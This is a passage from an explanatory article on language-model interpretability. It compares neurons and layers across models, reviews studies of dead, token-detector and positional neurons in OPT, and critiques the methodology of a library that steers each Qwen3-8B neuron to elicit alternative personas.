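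Researchers can also compare whole layers without matching individual neurons. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) tests whether texts that have similar activations in a layer of one model also have similar activations in a layer of another. The layers can have different widths. When the researchers gave one model English book passages and the other German translations, the similarity between layers at corresponding depths was weaker but still visible. This suggests that some of the similarity comes from the text's meaning and not only its words, though the method can't identify the neurons responsible.

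Another option is to use a single dictionary of features for several language models, as *SharedSAE* (2026) describes. Each entry is meant to represent the same thing in every model, which probably explains some of the high median correlation between models. This was about 0.9, compared with 0.45 for the best matches between separately trained dictionaries. For raw entries of the residual stream, the median best match was only 0.14, which isn't surprising because the stream has no privileged basis. None of these figures is for MLP neurons.

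### Comparing populations

Two models can have similar populations of neurons even if no individual neurons match. Populations can be compared by how common each kind of neuron is at each depth, as was done for enrichment and depletion neurons in 12 gated models. In an older study, *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) counted several kinds of neurons in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so they only needed to record whether each neuron's activation was zero on each token. By loading one layer at a time, they could study even the largest model on a single GPU.

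Many neurons stayed inactive throughout a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, and Voita and colleagues called these neurons "dead". In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead, and all of the model's dead neurons were in the first half of the network. A dead neuron might still respond to something very rare. If we treat the tokens as independent, inactivity on 20 million of them shows, with 95% confidence, only that the neuron is active on fewer than about one token in 7 million.

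The researchers think large models have idle neurons in their early layers because these layers mostly represent words and short phrases. There are only so many of these, so a large model can give some of them their own neurons and still have neurons left over. Later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so none are idle. The explanation for the later layers fits the superposition hypothesis, but the study didn't test whether the neurons there were polysemantic.

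Many of the living neurons in the early layers were token detectors. A neuron counted as one if a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most detected variants of one word, such as forms with and without a capital letter. No layer's detectors covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it had not. Voita and colleagues found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens.

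They then used vocabulary projection to examine the token detectors' output vectors. As expected, these neurons promoted likely next tokens, but for over 80% of them, the output vector also pointed away from the tokens that activated the neuron. These neurons therefore remove the representation of the current token, which the model starts with but has to replace with a prediction of the next one. Researchers had assumed that later additions simply buried it. In the terms used for gated models, these neurons behave like depletion neurons, though they sit early in the network, as in GPT-2, instead of near the end.

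Other neurons responded to position instead of content. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured how much information a token's position gives about whether a neuron is active:

information = average over positions of [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

Here f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. A neuron that is active on 10% of tokens at every position scores 0. One that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second half scores 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The cut-off was 0.05.

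In the smaller models, many positional neurons switched on and off at regular intervals. Ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest model together covered all 2,048 positions. The largest models had no such neurons, and their positional neurons indicated position more loosely, for example by being active only near the start. Larger models also had more dead neurons and more token detectors.

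Unlike the other models, the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, and its neurons were not especially selective for particular tokens. It also differs from the others in applying normalisation after the attention and MLP layers instead of before them. Voita and colleagues took this as a sign that small design details can greatly affect how interpretable a model's parts are. It is a single model, so something else about its training could be responsible. Still, a difference between two families of models could easily come from a detail like the placement of normalisation.

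The category of dead neurons doesn't apply to most current models, because SiLU, unlike ReLU, is zero only when its input is zero. A gated neuron with a gate reading of −6 and a linear reading of 2 has an activation of about −0.03, which is tiny but counts as active under the definition used for OPT. By that definition, a model such as Llama 3 would have almost no dead neurons, even if many of its neurons did nothing useful. We can't count negative gate readings as inactive either, because a gate reading of −1 and a linear reading of −3 give an activation of 0.81.

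*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies sparsity in gated neurons by the strength of their activations. To compare a gated model with OPT, researchers could run the same text through both and count how often each neuron adds a vector longer than, say, 0.1% of the length of the residual stream vector. This cut-off is arbitrary, so they would have to check that the conclusion holds for several cut-offs.

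### Pushing every neuron and asking "Who are you?"

The *Neuron Persona Library* is a website that reports the same steering test on every MLP neuron of a model. Its anonymous makers credit earlier single-neuron steering experiments by Sauers. They pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, a chat model, up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" Without a push, it introduces itself as Qwen, a language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies they kept (3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, with neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off-topic.

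The pushes were very large. The makers didn't set the neuron's activation. They added its output vector to the residual stream after its layer, rescaled to a chosen length:

push = ± α × r × w_out / (length of w_out)

where r is the median length of the stream at that layer over the prompt's tokens, leaving out the first. They started with α = 1.25, which makes the added vector longer than the stream. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. If the push is at right angles to the stream, it shrinks the original content after normalisation:

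| α | Size of the original content after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 89% |

If the stream has length 60 and a neuron's output weights have length 0.5, the strongest push is equivalent to an activation of 150. The whole experiment took 1,891,603 replies. Since no push needed more than three retries, the strongest setting must have failed to give a coherent reply for at least 38% of the neurons and directions.

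Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, labelled the replies. It saw each reply and the model's normal answer, chose a category, named the persona if there was one, and rated the reply's weirdness and coherence from 0 to 10. No person has checked the labels. If Haiku wrongly labelled 1% of the replies without a persona as personas, those errors would make up a quarter of the 34,220 replies labelled as personas.

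The replies are also not fully reproducible. Changing only which prompts the computer processed together changed about a third of the replies under strong pushes. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 coming out the same when rerun in three arrangements.

The site also shows the share of persona replies in each layer. These shares could vary even if no layer had a special role in representing the model's identity, because pushes in earlier layers leave more layers to process the added vector. After a push in layer 7, dozens of later layers can turn the vector into a coherent answer. A vector added in the last layer acts on the token scores through the final normalisation, with no layers in between.

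### What a difference between models would show

The same procedure was run on other models to measure what share of each model's replies were persona, changed, off-topic, normal or incoherent. One of these models, talkie, was trained only on text from before 1931 and normally answers as a person of its time. For talkie, "normal" therefore means that it answers as an ordinary person, and "changed" means that it answers as an altered one.

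This makes talkie's persona share hard to compare with Qwen's. Suppose that, under pushes, both models answered "I am a farmer" 5% of the time and "I am a water-hen" 2% of the time. The farmer would count as a persona for Qwen but as an ordinary person for talkie, so Qwen's persona share would be 7% and talkie's 2%, even though their replies were the same. To avoid this, the labeller could record whether each reply describes a human, an animal, an object or an AI, without being told which model wrote it. People should also check a sample of the labels for each model.

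Breen has made a separate library for the same model, *Who does Talkie say it is?*, with replies such as "Egyptian sin-cleanser" and "Rebellion personified". It covers only a sample of talkie's 547,840 neurons and concentrates on the later layers. Breen warns that it can't be used to estimate how common personas are. OpenAI's Codex chose many of the highlights for being surprising, so they are weak evidence of what a typical push does.

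Even between two ordinary chat models, keeping only the strongest coherent reply for each neuron could create a difference in persona shares. Suppose that in both models, 6% of pushes at strength 1.25 produce a persona, and 1% of pushes at strength 0.5 do. If one model stays coherent at 1.25 for 80% of its neurons and the other for only 30%, and the replies kept for the remaining neurons all come from pushes at 0.5, the persona shares will be 5% and 2.5%. The second share is lower only because more of that model's replies come from weaker pushes. Researchers could avoid this by testing every neuron at every strength and reporting the incoherent replies too.

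They would also need to add random vectors of the same length at each layer. If random vectors produced a persona 3% of the time, most of Qwen's 3.9% would reflect how it responds to any large disturbance. Two thousand random vectors would be enough for a margin of error of about one percentage point, so this test would take little compute compared with the original experiment.

Some of the personas probably result from the question about identity. Its answer usually starts with "I am", so anything that makes the model more likely to mention smallpox could produce "I am a smallpox virus". If the same intervention on the neuron made the model answer "smallpox" when asked for its favourite food, the neuron would seem to promote a topic and not an identity. The makers acknowledge that a neuron may act differently on other prompts. A comparison between models should at least include several ways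 of asking about identity and some unrelated questions.

Some models' default personas may be harder to shift than others'. According to Anthropic, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and further training then selects one of them, the Assistant. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of…* reports on experiments with Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. The researchers compared 275 roles and found a direction in the models' activations that separates roles like the Assistant from ghosts, hermits and other fantastical characters. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it adopt other identities more readily. A model that starts closer to the other end might therefore produce more personas under the same pushes, even if its individual neurons were no different. Testing two versions of one model with different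 chat training would help show whether a difference in personas comes from this starting point or from the neurons.

Finally, the test may not involve anything the neurons normally do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed vector that the model adds only in certain contexts. They found that the output vectors of carefully chosen neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, so the vectors can be meaningful. But the library adds the vector in every context, and at a strength the neuron might never reach. For example, neuron 271 could be inactive whenever someone asks the model who it is.

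To find out, researchers could record the neuron's activations on ordinary conversations, repeat the push within the range they observed, and ablate the neuron while the model answers questions about identity. They could also combine this test with matching neurons between models. If a neuron in Qwen and its closest counterpart in another model respond to the same text and produce similar personas when pushed, that would be much better evidence of a shared function than two similar totals.
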